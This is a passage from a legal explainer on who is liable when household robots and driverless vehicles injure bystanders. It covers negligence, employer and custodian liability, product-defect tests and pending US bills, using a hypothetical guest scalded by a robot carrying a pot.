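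Some bystanders, unlike the neighbour in her chair, are partly to blame for their injuries. The Safety Board listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as a contributing factor, and this conduct could have reduced her family's damages.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the accident as a side collision, and the robotaxi started moving to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

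Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million in a settlement. It also paid about $2.1 million in penalties to state and federal authorities, mainly for not fully disclosing the dragging. Neither payment produced a ruling on whether the software was defective. The settlement suggests that a company will pay millions to avoid a trial when its machine made an injury worse, even though someone else caused the original collision. The harmful movement was a programmed precaution, like a protective stop that makes a robot spill a pot.

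### Delivery robots and a humanoid's kick

The claims against robot companies are at a much earlier stage. Trudy Perez is suing Starship Technologies, which runs small wheeled food-delivery robots, over an accident in autumn 2023. She was 73 and working as a parking attendant in a garage at Arizona State University. According to her complaint, as summarised in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a robot crossed in front of her, then reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down. She says the fall fractured her spine and left her with a lifelong impairment.

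The university's police report supports part of this account. It describes the robot driving away after Perez fell and then reversing a second time, and the officer noted a cut on her arm. Doctors diagnosed the fracture later, so she may have to prove that the fall caused it. Starship gave the police the robot's video, which should help establish how she fell. No court has yet made any finding.

Perez accuses Starship of failing to operate the robot safely. Because Starship runs its own robots, she can sue it for ordinary negligence as the operator and may not need to prove a design defect. Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer, told KYMA that Arizona requires each delivery robot to be monitored remotely by a person and insured for at least $100,000. It is not yet clear whether the software or a remote employee put this robot into reverse. The insurance minimum would cover only a third of the neighbour's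 losses, and a spinal fracture can cost far more than the neighbour's burn.

Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, also mentions a New Jersey man who alleges that a robot hit him while he was cycling. He plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company. If Uber only took the order and the other company ran the robot, the case could test whether a delivery platform shares the operator's responsibility.

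In June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a child who was standing near it during a martial-arts performance. Nisevic and Ge report no serious injury. They ask whether the robot could perceive the child, whether its makers had set proper safety limits, and whether anyone was meaningfully in control, but they do not identify who was controlling it. Robots at such shows usually run rehearsed movements that a technician starts remotely. If this one did, the organisers' decision about where spectators could stand may matter more than anything its AI model did. No lawsuit seems to have followed.

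Nothing in the accounts of these three accidents suggests that a spoken or written instruction caused the robot's movement. Delivery robots normally get their destination from an app order, and a robot performing a martial-arts routine kicks as part of the routine.

### Nobody has yet sued over a misread instruction

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no reported case in the United States or Europe of a robot hurting a bystander by acting on its interpretation of a verbal instruction. The nearest equivalent may be McGee pressing the accelerator. Tesla argued that no car would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go'", but the jury still held the company partly responsible. However, the owner who said "quickly" used a word that could mean several things and did not switch anything off, whereas pressing an accelerator has one meaning and overrode some of Autopilot's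 controls.

A court would have to decide how much care the owner could leave to the robot. Tesla told McGee to watch the road at all times, and Uber paid Vasquez to do so. A home robot is worth buying largely because its owner can do something else while it works. A maker that sells the robot on that basis will find it harder to argue that the owner should have followed it across the dining room. But the maker could point out that the owner knew the water had just boiled and gave the order anyway.

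The road cases also offer little guidance on the liability of a separate model developer, because Tesla, Uber and Cruise each developed their own driving software. If the neighbour's robot runs on another company's vision-language-action model, the robot maker may blame the model, and the developer may blame the way the robot maker used it.

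## When is the person who gave the instruction, or the owner or operator, liable?

The most obvious person for the scalded neighbour to sue is whoever gave the robot the instruction. Perlo and colleagues ask policymakers to clarify whether the person who gave a robot its latest instruction should be at fault. American courts have no special rule for this, so they would apply the ordinary rule that the speaker is liable only if they were careless or meant harm.

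### Five ways to ask for the pot

American courts decide whether someone was careless by weighing how likely an injury was, how bad it could be, and how much trouble it would have taken to prevent. They judge this by what the person who gave the instruction knew or should have known, but that person doesn't have to have foreseen the exact accident. If a reasonable owner would have realised that the robot might spill boiling water on a guest, it doesn't matter that nobody could have predicted the robot would take the path behind her chair.

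Suppose the owner gave a careful instruction: "Put the lid on, carry the pot slowly, and keep away from the chairs." The robot left the lid off and went past the neighbour anyway. The owner may still have been negligent in giving this job to this robot. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, call this negligent selection, and point out that an AI agent can suit one task and not another. If the owner had seen the robot spill soup twice that week, the careful wording of the instruction would not be a defence to this claim.

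Now suppose the instruction was ambiguous. The owner waved at the counter and said, "Can you bring that over?", meaning the bread, and the robot brought the pot. Gabison and Xian observe that it is impractical to spell out every possible scenario when delegating a task, and a court would not expect an owner to. The owner was negligent only if a reasonable person would have noticed that the robot could respond by carrying boiling water towards a guest. If the owner was not negligent, the neighbour might find it hard to hold anyone liable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that some machine behaviour is difficult to attribute to either the operator or the manufacturer, particularly when nobody can identify a single flaw in the design.

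The instruction to hurry in the test case, "take that pot to the table, quickly", is the hardest to judge. Haste makes a spill more likely, a burn can be serious, and the word "quickly" was easy to leave out. But a person told to hurry with a boiling pot would still walk carefully, and an owner might reasonably expect a robot sold for housework to do the same. That defence weakens if the owner had already seen the robot take less care when told to hurry. The neighbour would still have to prove that the word "quickly" made a difference.

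A jury that wants to blame the robot may end up blaming the owner more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a company's data. About 36% put some of the blame on the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user, the victim or both instead of the company that deployed it. Some of this shift happened because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage, but in 27% the user or victim gained more than that would explain. None of the cases involved a robot. In a robot case, a jury would have little reason to blame a neighbour who was sitting in her chair, so the owner is more likely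 to get the extra blame.

Giving a plainly dangerous instruction, such as "pass me the pot over her head", is almost certainly negligent. The owner needs no knowledge of AI to see the risk, because the same request would be dangerous if a human waiter carried it out. Giving the instruction could even count as recklessness, which can lead to punitive damages. The robot maker may share the liability if it should have expected such misuse and made the robot refuse, as the next section discusses.

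If the owner said "tip the pot into her lap", the claim is for battery, the tort of deliberately causing harmful contact. The robot is only the means, like a thrown stone. Ayres and Balkin point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that legal rules about intention fit AI programs badly because the programs have none, but here the speaker has the intention. Foreseeability matters much less, since someone who wanted the burn is liable even if they thought the robot would probably refuse. Someone who said the same words as a joke, sure that the robot would refuse, did not intend the burn and would face a negligence claim instead. Home insurance usually excludes injuries that the policyholder meant to cause, so the neighbour could win a larger award for battery than for negligence but collect less of it.

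In California, an owner cannot defend against any of these claims by arguing that the robot acted on its own. A state law, AB 316, removes that defence from anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system, as Yao explains in *Acting with AI* (2026). The owner can still argue that they took reasonable care, or that the instruction did not cause the burn.

### When someone else gives the order

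Courts judge an adult guest who gives the order by the same standard as the owner, but a guest usually knows less about how the robot tends to behave. Courts compare a child who gives the order with a reasonable child of the same age, and many treat very young children as incapable of negligence. A stranger who shouts an order through an open window may also be liable, but the neighbour would have to find them to sue.

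She might therefore do better to sue the owner for letting them command the robot. Negligent entrustment means giving something to a person who the owner knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. An owner who tells a seven-year-old to ask the robot for anything while a pot is boiling on the stove has done something similar. Parents can also be liable for negligent supervision if they fail to watch a child whose behaviour puts others at risk.

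An owner who never restricted who could command the robot is harder to sue, because they did not entrust it to anyone. The nearest precedent may be cases about drivers who leave their keys in a parked car. Many American courts have refused to make such drivers pay for a thief's crash unless something made the theft and the crash especially likely. Courts would probably apply the same reasoning to the stranger at the window, but a command from a child who lives in the house is much easier to foresee. If the robot has a setting that limits it to certain voices, leaving it off in a home with small children looks careless. Detecting that someone is addressing the robot, as NEO does, does not establish that the person is allowed to command it.

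A fixed list of duties would make these cases easier to decide. Rachum-Twaig (2020) suggests duties to monitor the robot, build in emergency brakes, and provide continuing support and software patches. Designers, operators and users who failed in their duties would be presumed negligent, and those who met them would face only the ordinary rules. An injured bystander would no longer have to convince a jury of what a reasonable owner does with a kind of machine few people have owned.

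Businesses are already responsible for more than a host is. A shop or care home decides where the robot runs, at what hours and which staff watch it, so an injured visitor can blame a bad decision about any of these. Gabison and Xian call a failure to monitor an AI agent negligent supervision, and say that how much supervision is needed depends on the context. A robot carrying hot soup through a crowded care-home dining room would need more supervision than one folding towels in a locked laundry.

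### Employees and remote operators

Under the rule of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), an employer is liable for what its employees do at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Uber might have been liable for its safety driver under this rule. A shop is liable if its cashier carelessly tells the robot to hurry through a crowd and it injures someone.

The rule applies directly to a company's remote human operator. If a 1X employee was guiding the robot and turned too late, the neighbour would have to prove that the employee was careless, and 1X would then have to pay. 1X could avoid liability if the employee had been acting for purely personal reasons, such as swinging the pot towards the guest to frighten her. 1X might also argue that its operators work for an independent contractor. Courts would then look at who controlled how the operators did the work, and a company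 that trained them, wrote their instructions and supplied the controls would have trouble denying that it had that control. The owner who booked the session would not be liable for the operator's mistake, because the owner neither employs nor directs the operator.

### Could the robot count as an employee?

Scholars disagree about whether this rule should cover the robot's own mistakes. Lior (2020) argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* that it should. She compares an AI system to an employee who can never pay damages. The person who controls it, whom she calls the principal, can choose it carefully, supervise it and buy insurance, while the victim can do nothing to protect herself.

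Lior also thinks negligence law gives too little weight to how often people use a machine. An owner who has the robot carry boiling water every night exposes guests to more danger than one who does it once a year, even if both are careful each time. Strict liability would make the nightly user pay for the extra accidents, and the neighbour would not have to prove a defect.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) treats AI systems as agents without legal personality, whose conduct courts can attribute to the people behind them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that whoever can configure, constrain and stop an AI agent probably has the control required of an employer.

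A home owner can stop the robot and change its settings but cannot retrain it, so the principal may be the robot maker. Lior accepts that identifying the principal is an unsolved problem and that there may be more than one. Gabison and Xian point out that an agency relationship requires both sides to agree, which an AI system cannot do.

The comparison with employment also fails because an employer is normally liable for a wrong that the employee committed, and a robot cannot commit one. Lior replies that the principal is then directly liable. But this turns respondeat superior into a new strict liability rule, and a court would need a reason to adopt it beyond the robot's resemblance to an employee.

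Other scholars think the comparison is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (2023), Kim argues that describing AI as autonomous and unpredictable distracts from the human decisions that lead to harm. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch finds that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and need only adjustments to existing law. Lior now puts more trust in existing law too, writing in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* (2024) that it can work well even when nobody can see how the AI reached its decision.

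No American court appears to have held an owner liable for a robot in the way an employer is liable for an employee. Lior's points about insurance and frequency of use are good reasons to consider strict liability, but they don't show that the owner should bear it.

### Is a robot more like a dog?

Like robots, animals can move unpredictably and cannot be sued. American courts hold owners of wild animals strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes such animals dangerous. Under the traditional rule for dogs, owners are strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that their dog was unusually dangerous. Lawyers sometimes call this the "one free bite" rule, and many states have replaced it with stricter statutes.

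Under the dog rule, the robot's owner would be strictly liable for the burn if the robot had spilled hot liquid near people before. If this was the first time, the neighbour would have to prove negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 to people who release AI agents and lose control of them, but notes that the user may never have had any warning of dangerous behaviour if it is random and rare.

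Lior rejects the comparison with animals for other reasons. She sees no principled way to classify AI systems as wild or domesticated, or to recognise a dangerous tendency in a system whose decisions nobody can explain. She adds that animals have needs of their own, while people build AI systems to serve a purpose. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) observe in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that tracing harm from an object back to a person works best when the object is predictable and under that person's control.

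A robot also differs from a dog because its manufacturer can change its behaviour overnight. A spill by one robot, unlike a bite by one dog, may reveal a problem in every robot running the same model, and the manufacturer is far more likely than any owner to hear about it. The free-bite rule would therefore excuse most owners, and the manufacturer is the party that could reasonably have known about the problem.

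### Countries where the custodian pays without fault

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for harm done by things in their custody, so a French court would not need to compare the robot to a dog. In 1930, in a case about a lorry that had run over a girl, France's highest civil court ruled that custodians cannot escape liability by proving that they were careful. They must show that an outside event they could neither foresee nor prevent caused the harm. The victim's own fault can reduce the award.

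In 1941 the same court defined custody as the use, direction and control of a thing, and held that a man whose car had been stolen was no longer its custodian when the thief killed someone with it. The host who owns the robot, keeps it at home and sends it for the pot would normally be its custodian. The neighbour could therefore recover her 300,000 euros from the host under all five versions of the instruction, including the careful one. The host could then try to recover the money from the robot maker.

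A stranger who took over the robot might become its custodian, as the car thief did, and so might 1X during a remote session. French courts have also sometimes made the manufacturer responsible for a thing's internal structure and the user only for how they handled it. An owner could argue for the same split if the fault lay in the AI model. A child who took charge of the robot could also be liable, because in 1984 the court held that a three-year-old was the custodian of a stick that had injured a playmate. Parents generally have to pay for harm their children cause.

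Italy has a similar rule, while Belgium holds the custodian liable without fault only if the thing was defective. The European Parliament once proposed strict liability for some AI operators across the EU (covered in a later section).

Under section 823 of the German Civil Code (BGB), a person who unlawfully injures someone has to pay compensation only if they acted intentionally or negligently. German courts expect people who control a source of danger to take reasonable precautions, so an owner who knew that the robot spilled things would probably be liable. But if the owner gave the careful instruction and had no warning, the neighbour's claim against the owner would fail, and she would have to turn to the robot maker. Whether the hurried instruction was negligent would be as debatable as in the United States. German law is stricter about pets. If the owner's dog had knocked the pot over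 the neighbour, the owner would have to pay even without being at fault.

### Sorting cases by how much the user decided

Yao's 2026 framework tries to settle the user's share of responsibility by looking at how much the user decided. It separates three situations relevant to robots:

- The user controls each step, and the AI is a tool. An owner who steers NEO with a headset comes close to this.
- The user sets the goal, and the AI chooses how to reach it. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods.
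- The AI drifts away to a goal that the user never set. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons work for a private errand, and the user is not liable at all. (Lior, by contrast, thinks an AI system has no private errands to run.)

A court would use the system's log to answer four questions about the harmful step. Did a person set a goal? Do the recorded steps connect that goal to the harm? Did the user's permissions cover the step? Did the system do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting a third party, without asking for confirmation? In the test case, the owner set the goal, the path past the chair served that goal, and carrying the pot was permitted. But the robot carried boiling water past a guest without asking for confirmation. Yao would therefore place liability mainly on the developer, or on whoever deployed the system, for failing to build in a check.

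The five instructions come out as follows:

| Instruction | Ordinary American negligence or battery law | Yao's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and careful | Speaker not liable, unless they knew the robot was unfit for the job | Developer or deployer, because the robot departed from the approved method |
| Ambiguous | Speaker probably not liable | Probably developer or deployer, but the category is unclear |
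| Hurried | Could go either way | Mainly developer or deployer, because the robot chose the path |
| Plainly dangerous | Speaker negligent | Speaker, because they chose the method; developer may share the blame |
| Meant to injure | Speaker liable for battery | Speaker, because the harm was the goal |

The ambiguous instruction is hard to classify because the robot pursued a goal it had misunderstood. The log would connect the owner's words to the pot, but the owner never wanted the pot. Under the contractor comparison, a careful instruction can count against the user. Someone who specifies the lid, the speed and the route controls more of the method, and so looks more like an employer, than someone who just says "bring the pot". Yao can avoid this problem only by focusing on whether the user approved the particular step that caused the harm.

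The framework also gives no general rule for dividing liability between a robot's maker and a business that uses the robot. Someone injured by a robot in a home would usually sue the maker, but in a shop the deployer may be the shop itself. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get used to approving every request for confirmation. An owner who taps "yes" without reading could take on more of the blame.

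Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, prefer to weigh each person's contribution as light, moderate or heavy. In their example, a user's contribution is light if they give an AI system an ordinary research task and heavy if they knowingly tell it to bypass access restrictions. On this scale, the ambiguous instruction would be light, the hurried one could be light or moderate, and the one meant to injure would be heavy. A jury would still have to turn the label into a percentage. Their *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that human and machine contributions are often impossible to separate, and favours strict liability for businesses or no-fault compensation in such cases.

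Yao's proposal on missing evidence may help the neighbour most. The company that faces liability often controls the log, so Yao would let courts treat a missing or incomplete log as evidence of a defective design, or make the company disprove the neighbour's account. A complete log could also help the owner by showing what they said and whether the robot had chosen its path before it heard the word "quickly".

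## When is the robot's maker liable under American law?

If the owner was not careless, the neighbour's best remaining option is to sue the robot's maker, a company she has never dealt with. In the early 1960s American courts began to hold makers strictly liable to people who bought or used defective products. But in 1965 the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the leading summary of tort law, reported that courts had not yet extended this rule to bystanders.

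In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to cover injured bystanders, and courts across the country have since done the same. Sandra Elmore was driving her six-week-old Rambler station wagon when a driver behind her saw heavy sparks underneath it. The Rambler swerved onto the wrong side of the road and hit Anna Waters's car. An engineer concluded that the drive shaft had come loose and dug into the road. Waters had never bought or used the Rambler, but the court allowed strict liability claims against its manufacturer and dealer.

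The judges wrote that if the law treated bystanders and buyers differently at all, it should protect bystanders more. Buyers can inspect a product and choose a reputable manufacturer, while bystanders usually can't. The robot's owner could have compared models and their safety figures, but the neighbour who came to dinner had no such chance. The court's reasoning applies where injury to bystanders is reasonably foreseeable, and a company that sells robots for homes can foresee that guests will be near them.

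The court included dealers partly because a dealer may be the only business the victim can realistically sue. This would help someone injured by a robot from a Chinese company with no American office. Many states have since passed laws protecting shops that only resold a product, though these often make an exception when the manufacturer is bankrupt or cannot realistically be sued.

### Three kinds of defect

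The neighbour still has to prove a defect. Most courts recognise three kinds, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, set out in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* in 1998. The Restatement is not a statute, and each state's courts decide how much of it to follow. Section 2, part of which Open Casebook reproduces, defines the three kinds as follows:

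- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving that design out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided those risks, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

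A manufacturing defect would be the simplest claim to argue. If a loose sensor in this particular robot's wrist kept it from detecting that the pot was tilting, the neighbour would not have to show that the design was defective. Design claims are less strict than the term "strict liability" implies. As Gabison and Xian note, courts may compare the maker's design with the available alternatives, which comes close to judging whether the maker was careless.

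A mistake by the AI model is harder to classify. The neighbour could argue that the maker intended the robot to carry pots without spilling, so the spill departed from the intended design. The maker would reply that every robot of this type runs an identical copy of the model, and any of them could have done the same. Courts would probably agree with the maker and treat the mistake as a question of design. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would settle this by defining an AI system's design to include its training data, its testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors".

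### What an ordinary consumer would expect

American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The neighbour could argue, without having to explain how the AI model works, that anyone would expect a household robot with a boiling pot to keep away from a seated guest.

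California restricts this test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Its supreme court explained in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that ordinary people know a car should not explode while stopped at a traffic light, but not how its frame should behave in every kind of collision. Few jurors have lived with a robot, but nearly all have carried a pot of hot water, so the neighbour would present the case as one about carrying hot water, and the maker as one about balance control and path planning. She would have a good chance if the robot had flung the pot across the room, but the outcome is less certain if water slopped over the rim while the robot moved at walking pace.

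Companies object that the test is too loose. FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* argues that it lets juries condemn a design after a single incident, on "subjective, capricious and unscientific opinions". The test can also fail bystanders, because consumers expect less of a product once they know its faults. If home robots became notorious for spilling things, a spill would no longer fall below what an ordinary buyer expects, and a guest injured by one would lose protection.

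### A safer way to carry the pot

Under the second test, called risk-utility, the court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The Restatement's version requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. *Constructing a Roof Before the Foundation Is Prepared*, a law review article, called this version "a wish list from manufacturing America" and said it was more restrictive than negligence. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* says part of the controversy is over whether claimants must prove an alternative design or may simply offer one as evidence.

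The neighbour's chances depend partly on the state where she was burned. Many states require a claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, but Florida's supreme court refused to require this in 2015. In California, a claimant who relies on the risk-utility test only has to show that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

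If the injured bystander does need to show an alternative design, it doesn't have to be on sale already; a qualified expert can explain why it was practical. In *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.* (1970), a reversing earth-moving machine had killed a man standing behind it. His family's expert said mirrors would have reduced the driver's large blind spot, and the California Supreme Court ruled that a jury should hear the case.

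The neighbour's expert could propose that the robot slow down near people by default. Halving NEO's walking speed would add about two seconds to a three-metre trip, a minor delay compared with a serious burn. The maker would answer that people are nearby most of the time in a home, so the robot would do everything slowly. The expert could limit the rule to trips with open containers, which the cameras can usually recognise. Slosh depends on both speed and sudden changes in speed, so the rule should also require gentle starts and stops.

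The maker could easily add a request for confirmation, but it would be harder to show that this would have prevented the burn, because an owner in a hurry might have said yes without thinking. Asking only "Are you sure?" would mainly help the maker blame the owner. The robot would have to describe the danger, for example by saying "Your guest is next to the shortest path. Should I go round?"

If the robot had refused to carry hot liquid past a person, this accident would not have happened. But the owner would then probably have carried the pot, and might have spilled it too. A maker with evidence that its robot spills less often than people do could argue that refusing would cause more burns overall. That argument works against a robot that refuses to carry hot liquid at all, but is much weaker against one that takes another route or waits until the guest has moved.

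Slowing down and going round therefore look like the strongest alternatives, and an expert could propose them together. They keep nearly all of the robot's usefulness and don't depend on the owner's attention. The robot would need to recognise that the pot might be hot, which it could do by seeing the pot on the stove or using a cheap heat sensor.

The maker may object that no industry standard sets how far a robot with a boiling pot should stay from a chair. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp* (1972), where a metal hasp had broken in a bread van. The company argued that nobody could call the hasp defective without an established standard for such parts, and that the driver's expert had applied his own. A published standard would still make the neighbour's case easier, as Michael Payne's estate found when it had no evidence of what other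 robot manufacturers did.

### Warnings the neighbour would never read

The neighbour could also claim that the maker should have warned the owner. Makers don't have to warn about obvious dangers, such as burns from boiling water. But an owner may not know that the word "quickly" makes the robot take the shortest path, even when that path runs close behind a guest. The judge in *Benavides v. Tesla* drew a similar distinction between the danger of not watching the road and the danger of relying on Autopilot.

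The neighbour will never see the manual or the app, so a warning protects her only if the owner reads it, remembers it and acts on it. To win a claim for failure to warn, she has to show that a proper warning would have changed what the owner did, although many states help her by presuming that users follow adequate warnings. If the manual did contain a warning, the maker could blame the owner for ignoring it.

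The Restatement limits that defence. According to its official commentary, a maker that could reasonably have designed a danger out of the product generally can't rely on a warning instead. One useful design change would be to have the robot announce, "Hot water behind you." Unlike a manual, the announcement would reach the person at risk, who could then lean forward or ask the robot to stop.

### Instructions the maker should expect

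Makers have to allow for misuse that they can reasonably foresee. For example, people stand on kitchen chairs to reach high shelves, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though chairs are for sitting.

A robot that takes orders in everyday language will receive careless ones, because its users will include children and people who are in a hurry, joking or drunk. If the owner says "pass me the pot over her head", the maker can't plausibly claim that nobody could have expected such an order. The maker may even have records of users regularly giving dangerous instructions, and the manager's testimony in Wanda Holbrook's case shows how damaging such evidence can be. The owner is probably negligent too, but in most states this would reduce the maker's share of the blame without removing it.

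Robot makers know that a user's instructions can sometimes override an AI model's safeguards. An expert could therefore propose limits in the safety layer that no instruction can change, such as a maximum speed near people or a ban on lifting open containers above head height.

The maker has a better defence if the owner deliberately ordered the robot to tip the pot into the neighbour's lap, because courts are more willing to treat an intentional crime as the sole legal cause of an injury. But a jury might still find the design defective if the robot obeyed, because refusing to pour boiling water on a person is among the most basic safeguards a home robot could have.

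### Proving a defect in a machine that varies

The robot can move differently each time it is given the same instruction, so one successful run is weak evidence that it is safe. A robot that spills once in 50 trips will usually look safe in a demonstration, such as a video the maker could show the jury of it carrying the pot.

An expert would do better to measure how often the robot spills. Suppose the expert has the same version of the robot carry a pot of cool water past a dummy in a chair 1,000 times, and it spills on the dummy 20 times. In another 1,000 trials at a lower speed near people, it spills 5 times. The lower speed prevented 15 of 20 spills, or 75%, so it would more likely than not have prevented the neighbour's burn. If it had only reduced the spills to 12, a 40% reduction, it would still be safer, but the neighbour could not show on these numbers alone that it would probably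 have prevented her burn. Courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about toxic chemicals.

For this test the expert needs the version of the AI model that was running that evening, which the maker controls. American courts can order a defendant to hand over relevant documents, data and software before trial, in a process called discovery. The neighbour's lawyer should immediately write to the maker and demand that it preserve the logs. If the maker later destroys them, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the logs were unfavourable to the maker, but only if the judge finds that the maker meant to deprive the neighbour of the evidence.

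Discovery can also reveal why the maker chose its design. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes an imaginary trial over an app whose maker disabled its safety features by default because they put users off. The claimants' lawyers compare what the company sold with what it could have sold, and tell the jury, "They didn't have to design it this way." The scenario comes from lawyers at a firm that defends companies, so it shows what they fear, not how often such trials happen. A robot maker would face the same problem if its engineers had tested a slower speed near people and its managers had rejected it because customers got impatient.

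The neighbour can sometimes win without identifying a specific defect. Under section 3 of the Restatement, a jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not solely the result of other causes. Elmore and Waters relied on similar reasoning. Their engineer could not say whether loose fastenings or weak metal had released the drive shaft, but the car was almost new and nobody seemed to have touched the shaft since the sale. The court held that a jury could infer a defect that already existed at the time of sale.

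Section 3 would work well for the neighbour if the robot's arm had jerked and thrown the pot. Water slopping over the rim is a weaker case, because careful people also spill water and the owner had asked for speed. She would also have to show that a remote operator or a changed setting was not the only cause. She would probably use section 3 for a sudden malfunction and the alternative-design argument for a bad plan.

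The cost of an expert could decide whether a lawyer takes her case. Injury lawyers in the United States commonly take about a third of the award, which would be $100,000 if she wins the full $300,000. They usually pay the experts in advance and lose that money if the case fails. A lawyer might turn down a claim that needs 2,000 test runs with a robot, unless other people have been burned in the same way and can share the cost.

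### Is the software a product?

Product liability law covers only products. Under the Restatement, these are mainly physical goods, but other things count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. A robot clearly qualifies, even if it is leased, because courts generally treat companies that lease goods like sellers. Software built into a robot is part of the robot, as Judge Jarbou concluded about the control program in Holbrook's case.

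The best-known ruling on standalone AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), concerns a chatbot. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son took his own life following months of conversations with chatbot characters. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

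A robot's movements should be easier to bring under product law than a chatbot's words, because the path a robot takes behind the neighbour's chair is not an expression of ideas. Later rulings have not removed the uncertainty about AI in general. Ulmer and colleagues wrote in 2026 that courts had still not definitively classified AI as a product, but that this may matter less than it seems, because companies can lose early motions once a case resembles a familiar one about a missing safeguard.

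Gabison and Xian see a case for treating AI agents as services instead. Software has features of both a product and a service, they argue, and AI agents come closer to services as they become more autonomous. The law normally judges services by negligence, so the neighbour would have to prove that someone was careless. This approach would also reward a company for making its robot more independent. They also describe the opposing argument that strict liability suits AI because outsiders can't see how it works and users can't repair it.

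Courts judge a product as it was when the maker sold or distributed it. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that AI systems can change after that, which complicates the idea of a fixed design. If an overnight software update made the robot carry pots faster, the maker might argue that the machine it sold two years earlier was safe. The neighbour can fairly reply that the maker distributed the update too, so a court can judge the design as of that night.

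The injured bystander has a harder case if the maker learned of ten similar spills and could have reduced the robot's speed with an update, but never sent one. Under the Restatement, a seller may have to warn customers about dangers it discovers after the sale, but it generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller has already promised one. Those rules date from a time when a recall meant bringing machines back to a workshop. A court might expect more of a company that can correct every robot overnight at little cost, but no established rule requires the court to do so.

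### Bills in Congress

These rules are almost entirely state law, and as of early December 2026 Congress does not appear to have replaced or added to them for AI. The most relevant bill for the neighbour is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would class AI systems, including those built into other hardware, as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court, even if they had bought nothing from the developer.

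Much of the bill follows the Restatement, including the inference of a defect from the accident itself. It would make a few practical differences to the neighbour:

- She could recover reasonable legal fees, which American claimants normally pay themselves. That would make a $300,000 case more attractive to a lawyer.
- A foreign developer would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers before it offered its AI system there.
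- She would have four years to sue after she discovered, or should have discovered, the injury and its cause.
- According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the law would also cover lawsuits over injuries that happened before it passed.

The bill leaves unclear whether an injured person can sue over a system's design without showing an alternative design. Someone who claims that a developer designed its system carelessly must show one, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". But the bill also creates a separate strict liability claim for systems in an unreasonably dangerous condition, and that claim doesn't mention an alternative design. The neighbour would argue that she could use the second claim to avoid the requirement, and developers would argue that this makes the requirement pointless.

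The bill has little chance of passing in its present form. PolicyRisk lists two senators who joined as cosponsors in March 2026, but WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* showed no action by June beyond referral to a committee on the day the bill was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing AI bills that cover company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), so a successor is plausible.

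Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is aimed more directly at people in the neighbour's position, as it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would not help the neighbour, because it covers only hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

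Experts disagree about whether new statutes are needed. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that state tort law was flexible enough to apply to AI, but he still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). *Law Proofing the Future* argues against special rules for new technologies because they tend to favour the large companies that help shape them. The neighbour's case partly supports both sides, because existing law can deal with a spilled pot, but she may have to pay for a long dispute about how it applies.

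Congress could also make her position worse by overriding state law. The main proposals would affect her in different ways:

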